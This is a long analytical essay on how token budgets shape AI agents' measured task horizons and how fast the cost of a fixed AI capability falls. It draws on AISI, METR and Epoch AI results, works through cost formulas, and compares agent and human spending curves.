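In the main experiment, models could submit up to 999 answers in each run. In half the runs, the scaffold reported whether each answer was right. In the other half, it only confirmed that the answer was saved. Those runs continued until the tokens ran out or the model gave essentially the same answer three times in a row. A run counted as a success if any of its answers was correct. This is generous, since a customer who can't check the answers wouldn't know which one to use. When McFadyen and colleagues counted only the first or last answer in the runs without feedback, success rates fell on most benchmarks.

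Like METR, they ran each model only at the highest budget. They calculated the results for smaller budgets from the number of tokens the model had used in each run when it first submitted a correct answer. But here a model can keep working after submitting an answer, so it has less reason to hold back a finished solution until the end.

### Where larger budgets help

The table shows how much the average success rate rose when the budget went from the top of the usual range for published results to the experiment's limit. For HealthBench, which gives partial credit, it shows the change in average score.

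| Benchmark | Type of task | Usual budget (tokens) | Limit in the experiment | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TerminalBench | Command-line work | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Software engineering | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| FrontierMath | Mathematics | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert questions | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| HealthBench | Medical conversations | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

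The gains in software are small partly because the usual budgets there are already large. AISI's *More compute, more capability* (July 2026) reports that performance on the two software benchmarks rose by about 25% between 1 million and 10 million tokens. On HealthBench, by contrast, all six models stopped improving within the usual 16,000 tokens. AISI suggests that extra compute helps most when an agent can check its own work, for example by running code. The FrontierMath figure is based on only 12 tasks, and the gain varied widely between models.

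On the cybersecurity exercises, all ten models were still improving at 50 million tokens. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* (March 2026), a joint study with the testing company Irregular, found that success rates rise roughly with the logarithm of the budget, so each doubling adds about the same number of percentage points. Models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only after using between 10 million and 50 million tokens. AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time at 2 million tokens and 30% at 50 million. If every run used its whole budget, each success would take an average of 40 million tokens at the smaller budget and 167 million at the larger one, about four times as many.

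The same study is one of the few sources of dollar figures for runs this long. At the 50-million-token limit, the average run cost about $10 and the most expensive cost less than $60. A run that used the full budget therefore cost less than $1.20 per million tokens, close to the earlier estimate with caching. At that price, the 8 million tokens Rein mentioned would cost under $10. This supports his account over the $240 figure that Ord read from METR's chart, although AISI's exercises may involve a cheaper mix of tokens than METR's tasks.

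*When Agents Slow Down* (2026) tested four agent systems on four benchmarks with budgets from 100,000 to 100 million tokens. Every system kept producing better solutions, but beyond some point each tenfold increase in tokens helped less than the one before. From there on, continuing a single run has no lasting advantage over starting new ones.

The best way to divide a budget also depends on the model. McFadyen and colleagues compared one long run with ten runs a tenth as long, counting a task as solved if any run solved it. Splitting the budget raised the average success rate from 42% to 61% on Humanity's Last Exam, but only from 66% to 72% on TerminalBench. Newer models gained less from the split on all five benchmarks, and three of them did worse on FrontierMath. Customers who are used to retrying failed tasks may do better with a newer model if they let it work longer instead.

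### The doubling time depends on the budget

A token limit affects the horizon because longer tasks need more tokens. AISI compared the fewest tokens any agent had needed for each task with the time a person takes, using 211 of METR's software tasks and 78 of AISI's own cybersecurity exercises. The token counts followed a power law in human time with an exponent of about 0.7 to 1.0, though with a lot of scatter. On this estimate, a task ten times as long needs about five to ten times as many tokens.

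AISI's rounded examples suggest a steeper relationship: thousands of tokens for a one-minute task, millions for an hour and billions for a week. From a minute to a 40-hour week, task length grows 2,400-fold and token use grows roughly a million-fold. The exponent also combines many models, so it doesn't measure the elasticity within any one of them. Still, under either relationship, the longest tasks are the first to exceed a fixed token limit. The Last Ones takes an expert about 20 hours, and no model completed it with a budget below 30 million tokens.

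If newer models gain more from extra tokens than older ones, a fixed limit also slows the trend. Take two invented models released a year apart:

| | Horizon at 2.5 million tokens | Horizon at 50 million tokens | Gain from the larger budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older model | 15 minutes | 30 minutes | 2-fold |
| Newer model | 2 hours | 16 hours | 8-fold |
| Growth in a year | 8-fold | 32-fold | 4-fold |
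| Doubling time | 4 months | 2.4 months | 6 months |

At the smaller budget the horizon doubles three times in a year, and at the larger one it doubles five times. If the newer model had also gained only twofold, its horizon at 50 million tokens would be 4 hours and both budgets would give a doubling time of 4 months. A low limit therefore changes T_h only if the gain from lifting it changes between generations. In general,

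1/T_large = 1/T_small + 1/T_gain,

where T_large and T_small are the horizon's doubling times at the two budgets and T_gain is the doubling time of the gain.

AISI found this effect in its cybersecurity exercises. It estimated the 80% horizon at both budgets for frontier models released over the previous year, and the trend was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents* gives doubling times of 40 to 50 days at the larger budget and 67 to 91 days at the smaller one. The trend is 68% steeper if the lower ends of these ranges are compared and 82% steeper if the upper ends are. Both figures are somewhat higher than AISI's 60%, so the doubling times are best treated as approximate. They also come from few models, since AISI used only those at the frontier. The Decoder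 names five of the models tested: GPT-5, GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.8.

The choice of period affects the doubling time about as much as the compute budget does. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) gives a doubling time of 4.7 months, or 143 days, for a trend starting in late 2024.

| Token budget | Models | Doubling time of the 80% horizon |
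|---|---|---|
| 2.5 million | Late 2024 to February 2026 | 143 days |
| 2.5 million | The year before July 2026 | 67 to 91 days |
| 50 million | The year before July 2026 | 40 to 50 days |

The trend is about three times as steep in the last row as in the first, but more than a third of that difference comes from the newer models in the later period rather than from the larger budget.

The newest horizons are also uncertain, and the last point on the steeper trend is the least reliable. AISI estimates the frontier horizon in July at roughly 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens and 14 hours with 50 million. The longest exercise in the suite took 12 hours when AISI described it in May, so the 14-hour figure is an extrapolation unless AISI has since added longer ones. In May, AISI also said that success rates without the 2.5-million-token limit were too high to calculate a horizon.

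The figures also suggest that the two trends can't diverge for long. Suppose the horizon doubles every 79 days at the smaller budget, the middle of The Decoder's range. If the trend at the larger budget is 60% steeper, the gain from the extra tokens doubles every 79/0.6 ≈ 132 days. The sevenfold gain in July is 2.8 doublings, so the extra tokens would hardly have helped a year earlier. In AISI's March study, however, older models also gained substantially from larger budgets, so 60% may be too high. If the tokens a task needs are proportional to its length, 20 times the budget can extend the horizon at most about 20-fold. The gain would reach that limit in another 200 days, after which both budgets would give the same doubling time.

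A separate study of cybersecurity tasks also found that the horizon depends heavily on the budget. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports that the firm Lyptus Research measured a 50% horizon of 3.1 hours for GPT-5.3 Codex with 2 million tokens and 10.5 hours with 10 million. That is an elasticity of about 1.3 within the model, and AISI's July figures give about 1.5 for the frontier. Both are much lower than the 3.3 calculated for GPT-5 from METR's chart. This difference fits Greenblatt's expectation that the curves of newer models stay nearly straight until a longer horizon, but the comparison is rough because the GPT-5 figure is for software tasks and measures the budget in dollars.

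#### What a larger budget does to hourly cost

A larger budget makes T_h look better, but it raises the cost per hour of human work. At the July frontier, a budget of 2.5 million tokens gives a two-hour horizon, or 1.25 million tokens per human-hour. A budget of 50 million tokens gives a 14-hour horizon, or 3.6 million tokens per human-hour, which is almost three times as many.

Mixing budgets distorts the trend in both horizon and cost. Suppose an analyst measured the older of the two invented models at 2.5 million tokens and the newer one at 50 million. The horizon would grow from 15 minutes to 16 hours, a doubling time of two months, which is faster than at either budget alone. Tokens per human-hour would fall only about threefold, compared with 8-fold if both models were measured at 2.5 million tokens and 32-fold if both were measured at 50 million. The mixed comparison exaggerates the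 growth in capability and understates the fall in hourly cost. METR's series could be distorted in the same way, because METR changes its token limits between models.

### Growth under a fixed limit

AISI limits its regular cybersecurity series to 2.5 million tokens per task so that models remain comparable and their horizons measurable. Under this fixed limit, the 80% horizon doubled every 4.7 months between late 2024 and February 2026, growing about eightfold over 14 months. The longer horizons in this series therefore did not come from larger budgets.

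AISI's February estimate stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any one model was left out. Adding newer models changes it more. In November 2025 AISI had estimated 8 months, and in spring 2026 Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 did much better than even the 4.7-month trend predicted. AISI said in May that it couldn't tell whether these two models were an exception or the start of a faster trend. Mythos Preview solved all six of the exercises longer than eight hours on every attempt, and GPT-5.5 solved five of them every time, so the suite could measure little further improvement. The lengths of those six exercises are also less certain, because people had attempted only a few of them.

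Actual token use can grow even if the limit stays fixed. An early model might have given up after 500,000 tokens, while a later one used all 2.5 million. That fivefold increase could explain part of the eightfold growth in the horizon, but tokens per human-hour would still have fallen by more than a third. Once attempts at horizon-length tasks regularly use the whole budget, token use can't grow further, and each doubling of the horizon halves tokens per human-hour.

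Hourly cost would then stay the same only if the average price per token doubled as fast as the horizon. With a doubling time of 4.7 months, the price would have to rise almost sixfold each year. Zhu estimated that average list prices rose about 7% a year, so in this series T_c was probably longer than T_h. The conclusion is weaker for the frontier alone, because a new top model can belong to a more expensive tier than the one it replaces.

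Newer models may also be larger and use more computation per token, even if prices stayed the same. Training can also replace inference. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), estimates that a model trained with a tenth of the compute needs about 25 times as much inference compute to reach the same performance. It also finds that larger models gain more from each token on harder, longer tasks. Some of the growth under AISI's limit could therefore come from more expensive training, which T_c leaves out.

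METR's results are consistent with the view that larger budgets aren't the main cause of longer horizons. AISI calculated that METR's 80% horizons have doubled every 4.2 months since late 2024, though METR doesn't hold its token limits constant. If rising limits drove most of that growth, one would expect METR's trend to be clearly faster than the trend AISI measured with capped tokens. This is only weak evidence, because the two organisations' task suites cover different kinds of work.

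### Harder tasks or fewer tokens

Growth under a fixed limit could come from models that solve harder tasks or from models that need fewer tokens for the same task. McFadyen and colleagues found that newer models improved mainly in reach and reliability, and they estimated the size of each change. The table gives the estimated difference between the oldest and newest model on each benchmark, for a task of average difficulty. A dash means the change wasn't statistically significant or there were too few tasks to estimate it.

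| Benchmark | Increase in reach (points) | Fall in output tokens, tasks each model can solve | Fall in output tokens, tasks all models can solve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity exercises | 49 | 75% | 60% |
| TerminalBench | 25 | 33% | 39% |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 4 | 19% | 22% |
| FrontierMath | 63 | – | – |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 19 | – | – |
| HealthBench | 10 | 49% | 37% |

The savings are substantial, especially in cybersecurity, where the oldest and newest models came out only a year apart. The last column better reflects the cost of a given task because it compares all models on the same work. However, it counts only output tokens, and input tokens can make up much of an agent's bill.

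Whether an improvement counts as reach or efficiency also depends on the budget. Suppose an older model needs 4 million tokens for a task and a newer one needs 2 million. With a limit of 50 million tokens, both solve it, and the saving counts as a gain in efficiency. With a limit of 2.5 million, only the newer model solves it, so the same saving counts as a gain in reach. The finding that reach matters more comes from experiments with large budgets and may not apply to AISI's capped series.

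A rough calculation suggests that token savings could account for about half of the growth in the capped horizon, which rose almost sixfold a year. If total tokens fell by 60% in a year, as output tokens did on the shared cybersecurity tasks, and the tokens needed were proportional to task length, the same limit would cover tasks 2.5 times as long. That is about half of the sixfold growth on a logarithmic scale, and the rest would come from models' ability to do harder work. The 60% figure covers models up to April 2026, including some released after the February estimate, so the true share could be quite different.

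Progress was also uneven across tasks. AISI reports that newer models did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the suite. For a customer with one particular kind of work, a new model could cost more per success even if its horizon is much longer.

*Measuring AI agents' progress on multi-step cyber attack scenarios* (Folkerts et al., 2026) covers long exercises, including The Last Ones. McFadyen and colleagues cite it as evidence that differences between frontier models often become clearer at large budgets, which agrees with the results on the shorter exercises. In their own analysis of The Last Ones, three of the five models were still improving near 100 million tokens. Claude Sonnet 4.5 levelled off early, probably because the remaining steps were too hard for it, and Mythos Preview levelled off after completing most of the steps.

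This long exercise can't show whether reach or efficiency matters more, and McFadyen and colleagues exclude it from that part of their analysis because it is only one task. A model that completes 20 steps where its predecessor completed 10 may be able to do harder steps, or it may have used half as many tokens on each. Comparing the tokens each model used on the steps both completed would help distinguish these explanations.

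## How fast a fixed capability gets cheaper

AISI's experiments found that newer models often solve the same tasks with fewer tokens than their predecessors, so each task tends to get cheaper as new models come out. But the best models also take on longer tasks, which cost more, so the cost of using them can still rise. To find out which effect is stronger, an analyst needs the fixed-capability cost, which is the lowest cost of reaching a fixed level of performance at a given date.

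### The cost formula

Let c be the lowest cost, at time t, of one attempt at a task of length h by an agent that completes half of such tasks. A simple model is

c = k · h^a · 2^(−t/T_p),

where k is a constant and T_p is the time in which the fixed-capability cost halves. The exponent a is a cost elasticity at a single date, across all the models on sale. If a is 1, a task twice as long costs twice as much, and if a is 2, it costs four times as much. This differs from the elasticity within one model, because the customer can switch to a better model for longer tasks.

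At the frontier, h also grows, doubling every T_h days. Substituting h = h₀ · 2^(t/T_h) gives

1/T_c = a/T_h − 1/T_p

Suppose the horizon doubles every 131 days (T_h) and a fixed capability gets five times cheaper each year, so its price halves about every 157 days (T_p). If a is 1.6, then 1/T_c = 1.6/131 − 1/157, and T_c is about 171 days. The cost of a task at the horizon more than quadruples in a year, although each fixed task gets five times cheaper. Because T_c is longer than T_h, hourly cost and the cost ratio both fall, halving about every 560 days.

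Hourly cost rises only if a is greater than 1 + T_h/T_p, which is 1.83 in this example. The threshold depends on both rates:

| Yearly fall in fixed-capability cost | T_p | Threshold for a if T_h is 131 days | Threshold for a if T_h is 89 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7-fold | 477 days | 1.27 | 1.19 |
| 3-fold | 230 days | 1.57 | 1.39 |
| 5-fold | 157 days | 1.83 | 1.57 |
| 10-fold | 110 days | 2.19 | 1.81 |
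| 13-fold | 99 days | 2.33 | 1.90 |

The thresholds are lower in the last column because a faster-growing horizon moves the frontier to expensive tasks sooner, while prices fall no faster than before.

The formula also applies to customers who don't buy at the frontier. On a fixed budget per attempt, the length of the longest task an agent can complete with a 50% success rate doubles every a · T_p days, or about 250 days in the example. For a customer who will pay up to a fixed share of the human wage, that length doubles every (a − 1) · T_p days. If a is 1.6, that is 94 days, and affordable work catches up with the frontier. If a is 2.5, it is 236 days, and affordable work falls further behind, which is the outcome Ord warned about.

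### Cheaper scores and more expensive records

*The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) estimates how fast a given benchmark score gets cheaper and how fast the cost of the best score rises. It multiplies the number of tokens each model used in Epoch AI's benchmark runs by the lowest prices on archived pages of Artificial Analysis, a site that tracks AI prices, from April 2024 to November 2025. The resulting costs therefore include the extra tokens used in longer reasoning.

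Their main analysis leaves out any model that an earlier one had beaten on both score and price. For the rest, they fitted

log(price) = b₀ + b₁ · logit(score) + b₂ · date

The logit of a score s is log(s/(1 − s)), which stretches the scale near 0% and 100%. The equation has the same form as the cost formula, with the score in place of the horizon. b₂ gives the rate at which a fixed score gets cheaper.

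| Benchmark | Type of question | Yearly fall in price | 90% interval | Data points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science | 5.3-fold | 2.4 to 11.5 | 53 |
| OTIS Mock AIME | Competition mathematics | 11.7-fold | 5.3 to 25.9 | 42 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Software issues | 4.7-fold | 0.7 to 32 | 13 |

Gundlach and colleagues summarise the fall in prices as 5- to 10-fold a year. The evidence is weakest for the software benchmark, which is the most similar to METR's tasks. A factor of 0.7 would mean that prices rose by almost half each year, and Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that the software data are consistent with no progress. The decline is slower when all models are included, at 3.8-fold a year for science, 7-fold for maths and 1.6-fold for software.

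Over the same period, the cost of running the best-scoring model rose about 3- to 18-fold a year. Gundlach and colleagues give an example of how both trends can be true. If inference gets ten times cheaper but a slightly better score takes 100 times as much inference, a new record costs ten times as much as the old one.

The benchmarks' questions stay the same, so the 3- to 18-fold rise is a rise in cost per human-hour, as in the earlier fixed-suite example. Taken at face value, it supports Ord's view that hourly costs are rising.

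However, the result may not describe the current trend. The regressions for record-setting models have only 7 data points for science and 5 each for maths and software. The period also includes developers' one-time switch to reasoning models, which write much more before they answer.

Another comparison in the same paper suggests that higher spending mattered less in maths and software than in science. On GPQA Diamond, a science benchmark, the best models' scores improved 48% faster than scores at constant cost, so about a third of their progress coincided with higher spending. On SWE-bench Verified and the maths benchmark, the best models' scores improved only 12% and 14% faster. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning may have helped more with maths and software, without directly raising the cost of inference.

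#### Why prices fall, and which causes can last

To separate technical progress from competition, Gundlach and colleagues looked at open-weight models, whose prices should be close to running costs because hosts compete to serve them. Among efficient open-weight models, the price of a fixed score fell about 4.6-fold a year in science and 4.7-fold in maths. The maths price fell much faster across all models, at 11.7-fold a year. Competition may explain the difference, but it can lower prices only until providers' margins are gone.

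Excluding hardware improvements, better algorithms account for an estimated threefold yearly fall in cost. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* gives this estimate half the weight in its measure of efficiency progress, but notes that other measures are much higher. If only algorithms and hardware keep improving, T_p is about 165 days and the threshold for a is about 1.8, close to the original example. Without hardware gains, the threshold falls to about 1.6.

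Epoch AI's reply to Ord lists some of the technical causes. Developers can train a small model to imitate the reasoning of a large one (distillation). Better software makes each token cheaper to generate, and newer chips do more computation per dollar. Developers can also train models to reason more concisely, as Anthropic did between Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Sonnet 4.

The reply's main example compares o4-mini and GPT-5.2 on FrontierMath, where the cost of the same score fell roughly threefold in eight months, or a bit more than fivefold a year. Epoch AI put the general trend at very roughly 5- to 10-fold a year, which Ord's analysis of state-of-the-art models leaves out. The omission is a fair criticism of any claim that a particular task will stay expensive. It doesn't answer Ord's question about hourly cost at the frontier, because the formula allows hourly cost to rise even when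 the cost of a fixed capability falls tenfold a year.

#### The newest estimates

*The plunging price of thought* (Roodman 2026, with Luke Emberson), a report for Epoch AI, estimates a faster fall of about 47% per quarter, or 13-fold a year, since 2023. The report covers five benchmarks in maths, science and games. It finds the cheapest way to reach each score at each date, counting both the number of tokens used and their price.

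How fast the cost falls depends on the type of task. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, report annual declines of 7- to 10-fold for games and 16- to 19-fold for maths. In their most striking example, scoring 75% on GPQA Diamond cost 30 cents per question with one of OpenAI's o3 models and 0.04 cents with GPT-5.6 Luna less than 18 months later.

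This is a 725-fold fall, or more than 80-fold a year. Roodman and Bye find that costs fall fastest just after a model first reaches a score, by 66% a quarter on average, and that the fall slows to 32% a quarter two years later. They suggest that companies may briefly charge a premium for a new capability before competition removes it.

### Price per token and price per task

Many price series follow the price per token of models that reach a given score. An older series from Epoch AI found that this price fell 9- to 900-fold per year across six benchmarks, including 40-fold per year for matching GPT-4 on a set of PhD-level science questions. Gundlach and colleagues attribute their lower estimates to counting the tokens each model used, starting later and including many more models. In its reply to Ord, Epoch AI also says the older series isn't ideal evidence, because it doesn't account for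 reasoning models or tasks that benefit from longer outputs.

Ignoring output length can bias the estimate in either direction. Between o4-mini and GPT-5.2, the price per token roughly tripled while the cost of the same FrontierMath score fell by two thirds, so a per-token series would have shown a rise. *Razavi-Bench* (2026), which tests models on analog circuit design, found that the cost of a full-credit answer to a given question rose even though tokens got cheaper. On questions that both pre-2026 models and models since July 2026 answered with full credit, answer length grew faster than token prices fell.

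The median cost of a full-credit answer still fell, from $0.052 to $0.039, because cheaper models had become able to answer correctly. The cost of reaching a given overall score fell much more. A customer who always buys from the same part of the market may therefore pay more over time, while one who looks for the cheapest adequate model saves money.

In an earlier analysis, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues found that the price of input tokens at a given level of quality was falling almost twice as fast as the price of output tokens. This benefits an agent that mostly rereads its own work more than one that writes long chains of reasoning.

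#### An attempt to measure the price of a completed task

Zhu, whose index of prices per token fell about 40% a year at constant quality, also tried to build an index of prices per completed task. He multiplied each model's list price by the number of output tokens it used on a fixed set of tests, then estimated the price trend while controlling for capability. The table shows his results converted to percentages.

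| Method | Months covered | Yearly change in price | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| One regression for all months | April 2025 to July 2026 | +36% | −46% to +326% |
| Overlapping 7-month windows | September 2025 to July 2026 | +120% | −15% to +475% |
| Overlapping 13-month windows | March to July 2026 | −38% | −77% to +86% |

The estimated price more than doubles each year with the shorter windows and falls by over a third with the longer ones. The windows also produce estimates for different months, because a 13-month window needs more data before its first estimate. Every interval includes zero, and Zhu concludes that his data don't establish a fall in the price of completed work. He withdrew the per-task result from the first version of his paper.

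The main problem is that Artificial Analysis measured token use only once, in July or August 2026. Zhu had to apply those counts to all earlier months, so his series can't detect changes in how many tokens a given model uses. It also includes only 14 of the 87 models on Epoch AI's cost frontier, too few to test the 13-fold fall. His result is a good reason to collect better data, but it doesn't show that tasks have stopped getting cheaper.

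Zhu considers it better established that quality-adjusted prices per token fell faster than the prices of individual models, which barely changed. This holds for his central estimate under every treatment he compares, though the size of the difference varies a lot. The quality-adjusted index also fell in steps, when new models entered the market. Two months in 2025 account for half of the fall, and the index didn't fall from January to July 2026.

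Even the cheapest capable models in his data got cheaper much more slowly than Gundlach and colleagues' estimates. The lowest price per token fell about 37% a year among models above the median capability of January 2025, and about 57% among those above the 75th percentile, compared with 80% for a fivefold fall. The gap could come partly from newer models needing fewer tokens, which a per-token price doesn't capture, and partly from his data covering a later period.

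### Contamination and brittle models

All these estimates assume that two models with the same score have the same capability. If a new, cheap model was trained on the test questions, it can match an older model's score without being as capable. The fixed capability then seems to get cheaper faster than it does, and the estimated T_p is too short.

Zhu checked ten benchmarks he uses to compare older and newer models. Nine had enough data for his test, and on six of those, models from different years did better or worse than their general capability would predict. He considers this consistent with contamination, though models from different years also differ in other ways.

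Removing the six benchmarks hardly changed the ranking of models, but it reduced the estimated yearly price fall from 40% to 29% with his main method, and from 59% to 32% with the method that ignores measurement error in capability. The 29% estimate is no longer clearly different from zero. The price index depends on the estimated distances between models, which can change even when the ranking doesn't. The regression by Gundlach and colleagues also depends on distances between scores. Roodman's approach of finding the cheapest model at a fixed score avoids this problem, but a contaminated model can still reach the score too cheaply.

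A cheap model can also match a more expensive one on some tasks and do much worse on others. Epoch AI acknowledges that heavily distilled models seem more brittle and do disproportionately well on benchmarks, so part of the measured fall in price may not carry over to other work. It suspects that models below a certain size can't be good general agents, however well developers distil them. If so, the fall in price would eventually slow.

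*From BERT to Frontier Agents* (2026) compares GPT-5.6 Luna with GPT-5.5, the flagship OpenAI had released eleven weeks earlier. Luna costs a fifth as much per token and does better on 9 of the 23 benchmarks reported for both models, but worse on the other 14. It is particularly weak at recalling information from long texts and at the hardest academic reasoning. Poor recall could matter a lot for an agent that has to keep track of several hours of its own work. On the 9 benchmarks where Luna does better, flagship capability became much cheaper in less than three months, but Luna can't replace GPT-5.5 for a customer who needs everything the older model can do.

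Another limitation is that most of the benchmarks use questions with short, checkable answers, whereas METR's longer tasks take an agent many steps. Pplware's *Nem a eletricidade, nem as baterias*, a press account of Roodman and Emberson's report, says they similarly warn that good benchmark results are not the same as useful work. A 13-fold yearly fall is therefore best treated as an optimistic assumption for agents on long tasks.

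### Combining the price fall with the slope at the frontier

The price series give an estimate of T_p, but whether hourly cost rises or falls also depends on a. The closest available figures for a are the elasticities within individual models. In cybersecurity, the horizons measured at different budgets implied an elasticity of about 1.3 to 1.5. If a were in this range and prices fell fivefold a year, hourly cost would fall.

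Ord's figures for GPT-5 implied a much higher elasticity of 3.3 between 45-minute and two-hour tasks. If a were 3.3 and T_p were 157 days, the cost at the horizon would double every 53 days, or grow more than 100-fold a year. This is implausible because it far exceeds the steepest rise Gundlach and colleagues found for record-setting models.

This calculation is flawed because it combines the slope at the frontier with an average price fall. Costs rise most steeply near the limit of what the best model can do. *Razavi-Bench* found this pattern across models. All 150 answers together cost less than $3 at a score of about 88% and about $8 at 95%, but the last 3.5 points cost another $20. This steepness also makes the price of a newly reached capability fall quickly.

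For example, the hypothetical model used earlier to explain sweet spots reached a horizon of 120 minutes for $10 and 165 minutes for $100. A successor with a 38% longer horizon at every budget would reach 165 minutes for $10. With a doubling time of 131 days, the horizon grows that much in about two months, so the price of a task at the old model's limit would fall from $100 to $10 in that time. This could help explain why Roodman and Bye find the fastest price falls just after a capability appears, even without a temporary premium.

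It therefore makes more sense to combine GPT-5's steep slope with the initial price fall of 66% a quarter. That rate is equivalent to a fall of about 75-fold a year, which gives a T_p of 59 days and raises the threshold for a to 3.2. If a is 3.3, T_c is about 123 days, almost the same as T_h, and hourly cost rises very slowly. If a is 2.8, as in the alternative reading of GPT-5's curve, T_c is about 230 days and hourly cost falls.

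These numbers come from different tasks and are too rough to establish the trend. But they show that a steep cost curve and a rapid price fall can nearly cancel out, and that a small error in reading one chart can reverse the result.

### How long a buyer has to wait

For a customer with a particular task, the fall in fixed-capability cost matters more than the frontier trend. If an AI can already do the task but costs too much, then

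waiting time = T_p · log₂(current cost / affordable cost)

The table gives the wait in months at four rates of price decline. The slowest is 1.7-fold per year, which Gundlach and colleagues found for the lowest band of GPQA Diamond scores. They found a 31-fold yearly fall for the highest band.

| The task now costs | 1.7-fold a year | 5-fold a year | 10-fold a year | 13-fold a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
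| 2 times too much | 16 | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| 10 times too much | 52 | 17 | 12 | 11 |
| 100 times too much | 104 | 34 | 24 | 22 |

Epoch AI gives the example of an AI that can replicate the web interface of a complex economic model at a cost of $50,000. If the cost fell tenfold each year, it would be $5,000 after one year and $500 after two. If it fell fivefold each year, it would take almost three years to reach $500.

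How long a price drop takes also depends on the capability's age. If the quarterly price decline slows steadily from 66% to 32% over two years, a new capability gets ten times cheaper in about 7 months and 100 times cheaper in about 16. For a capability that is already two years old, another tenfold drop would take about 18 months, even if the price kept falling by 32% a quarter.

Ord's figures for o3 give a more realistic case. At its full horizon, o3 cost $350 an hour, compared with the $120 he used as the human wage. If that cost fell fivefold a year, it would match the wage in about 8 months. It would reach $60 an hour, the break-even point for a customer who pays a person to redo the failures, in about 13 months. By Ord's figures, GPT-5 reached $120 an hour four months after o3, and on slightly longer tasks, though he doubted the prices for both models.

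The formula covers only the cost of the AI. A reader commenting on Roodman and Bye's article expected the price of finished work to fall much more slowly, because it also includes retries, software and a person who approves the result. Suppose an attempt costs $100 and checking it costs $20 of someone's time. If the price of an attempt falls tenfold each year, it would be $1 after two years, but the total would have fallen from $120 to $21, less than sixfold.

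According to Pplware's report on the Epoch AI study, customers also have to keep switching to the cheapest adequate model, and most don't. Zhu found that the list prices of individual models fell only about 7% a year. At that rate, a customer who stayed with one model would wait about ten years for the price to halve.

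## Comparing agents with human labour at the same cost

A customer waiting for an agent to get cheaper wants its price to fall below what a person would charge for the same work. Evaluators can check whether it has by giving people and agents the same task and recording how well each does at every level of spending. They can then compare the two curves at the same cost, without having to fit two trends and compare their growth rates.

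### Ways to read the two curves

In July 2026, METR reviewed the main ways to summarise such curves. It writes s_A(x) for the score an agent reaches after spending x dollars, and s_H(x) for the score a person reaches. Here is an invented example in which both try to make a program run faster:

| Spending | Speed-up by a person | Speed-up by an agent |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 1% | 2.5% |
| $2,000 | 2% | 4% |
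| $4,000 | 4% | 4.5% |
| $8,000 | 8% | 4.8% |

Most benchmarks report the score at fixed expenditure, which is s_A(x) at a chosen budget. At $2,000, the agent scores 4%. This measure works well if agents stop improving at a low budget. If they keep improving, as they did in AISI's cybersecurity exercises, the score depends heavily on the budget.

An alternative measure is the expenditure at fixed score, which is the least an agent must spend to reach a chosen score. For a 4% speed-up, it is $2,000. The measure has no finite value if the agent can't reach the score at any price. This makes it awkward for comparing generations of models, since new models often reach scores that older ones couldn't.

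METR calls the ratio of human to agent cost at a given score "human-relative cost". It is the inverse of the cost ratio. In the example, it falls from 2.5 for a 2.5% speed-up to 2 for a 4% speed-up and 0.6 for a 4.8% speed-up, so reporting a single value can be misleading.

The expenditure horizon is the largest budget at which the agent does at least as well as a person:

expenditure horizon = sup{x ≥ 0 : s_A(x) ≥ s_H(x)}

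In the example, the curves cross at about $4,500, so a customer gets more from the agent below that budget and more from a person above it. If agents beat people at every budget, the curves never cross and the expenditure horizon has no finite value, but human-relative cost can still be used. The expenditure horizon is also unstable when the curves have similar slopes, because a small error in either curve can move the crossing a long way.

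METR defines the customer's saving, which is different from the expenditure horizon, as the largest gap between what a person would charge for the agent's result and the cost of running the agent. In the example, the saving is $2,000, reached when the customer has spent $2,000 on the agent. The next $2,000 would buy only another 0.5% improvement from the agent but 2% from a person, so the customer should switch to a person at that point. This assumes that the agent's work hasn't made further improvements harder for the person to find.

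### Why the curves cross

RE-Bench (2024) and PaperBench (2025), two benchmarks of AI research work, both found that agents did better than people at small budgets and worse at large ones, according to METR. This is puzzling because if an agent gets more out of $1,000 than a person does, a customer should be able to run it twice and get twice the gain.

METR explains this with what it calls an apple-picking model, in which the apples are possible improvements and agents can reach only some of them. The first run finds most of the improvements an agent can find, and the next run finds little more. A person works more slowly but can also find the rest. Under this model, an agent's advantage depends on how much work other agents have already done on the problem, but not on how much people have done. An expenditure horizon measured today could therefore be shorter than one measured last year,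 even with a better AI model, if agents had made the easy improvements in the meantime.

Comparing T_h with T_c can't reveal a crossing, because it uses only one point on each model's curve. Suppose an analyst knows only that the agent in the example reached its plateau at $8,000, with a 4.8% speed-up that a person would deliver for $4,800, a cost ratio of 167%. If the agent had gained a steady 0.6% for every $1,000, it would have been worse than a person at every budget, and its expenditure horizon would be zero. If it had made nearly all its progress in the first few hundred dollars, its expenditure horizon would be almost $4,800, and customers with small jobs would save a lot. T_h and T_c would be the same in both cases.

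### The NanoGPT speedrun

METR first tried the expenditure horizon on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model (124 million parameters) as fast as possible. Contestants must use eight Nvidia H100 chips and reach a fixed accuracy at predicting text, but they may change almost everything else about the training. Between May 2024 and April 2026, 82 successive records cut the time from about 45 minutes to under 2 minutes.

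#### What people spend

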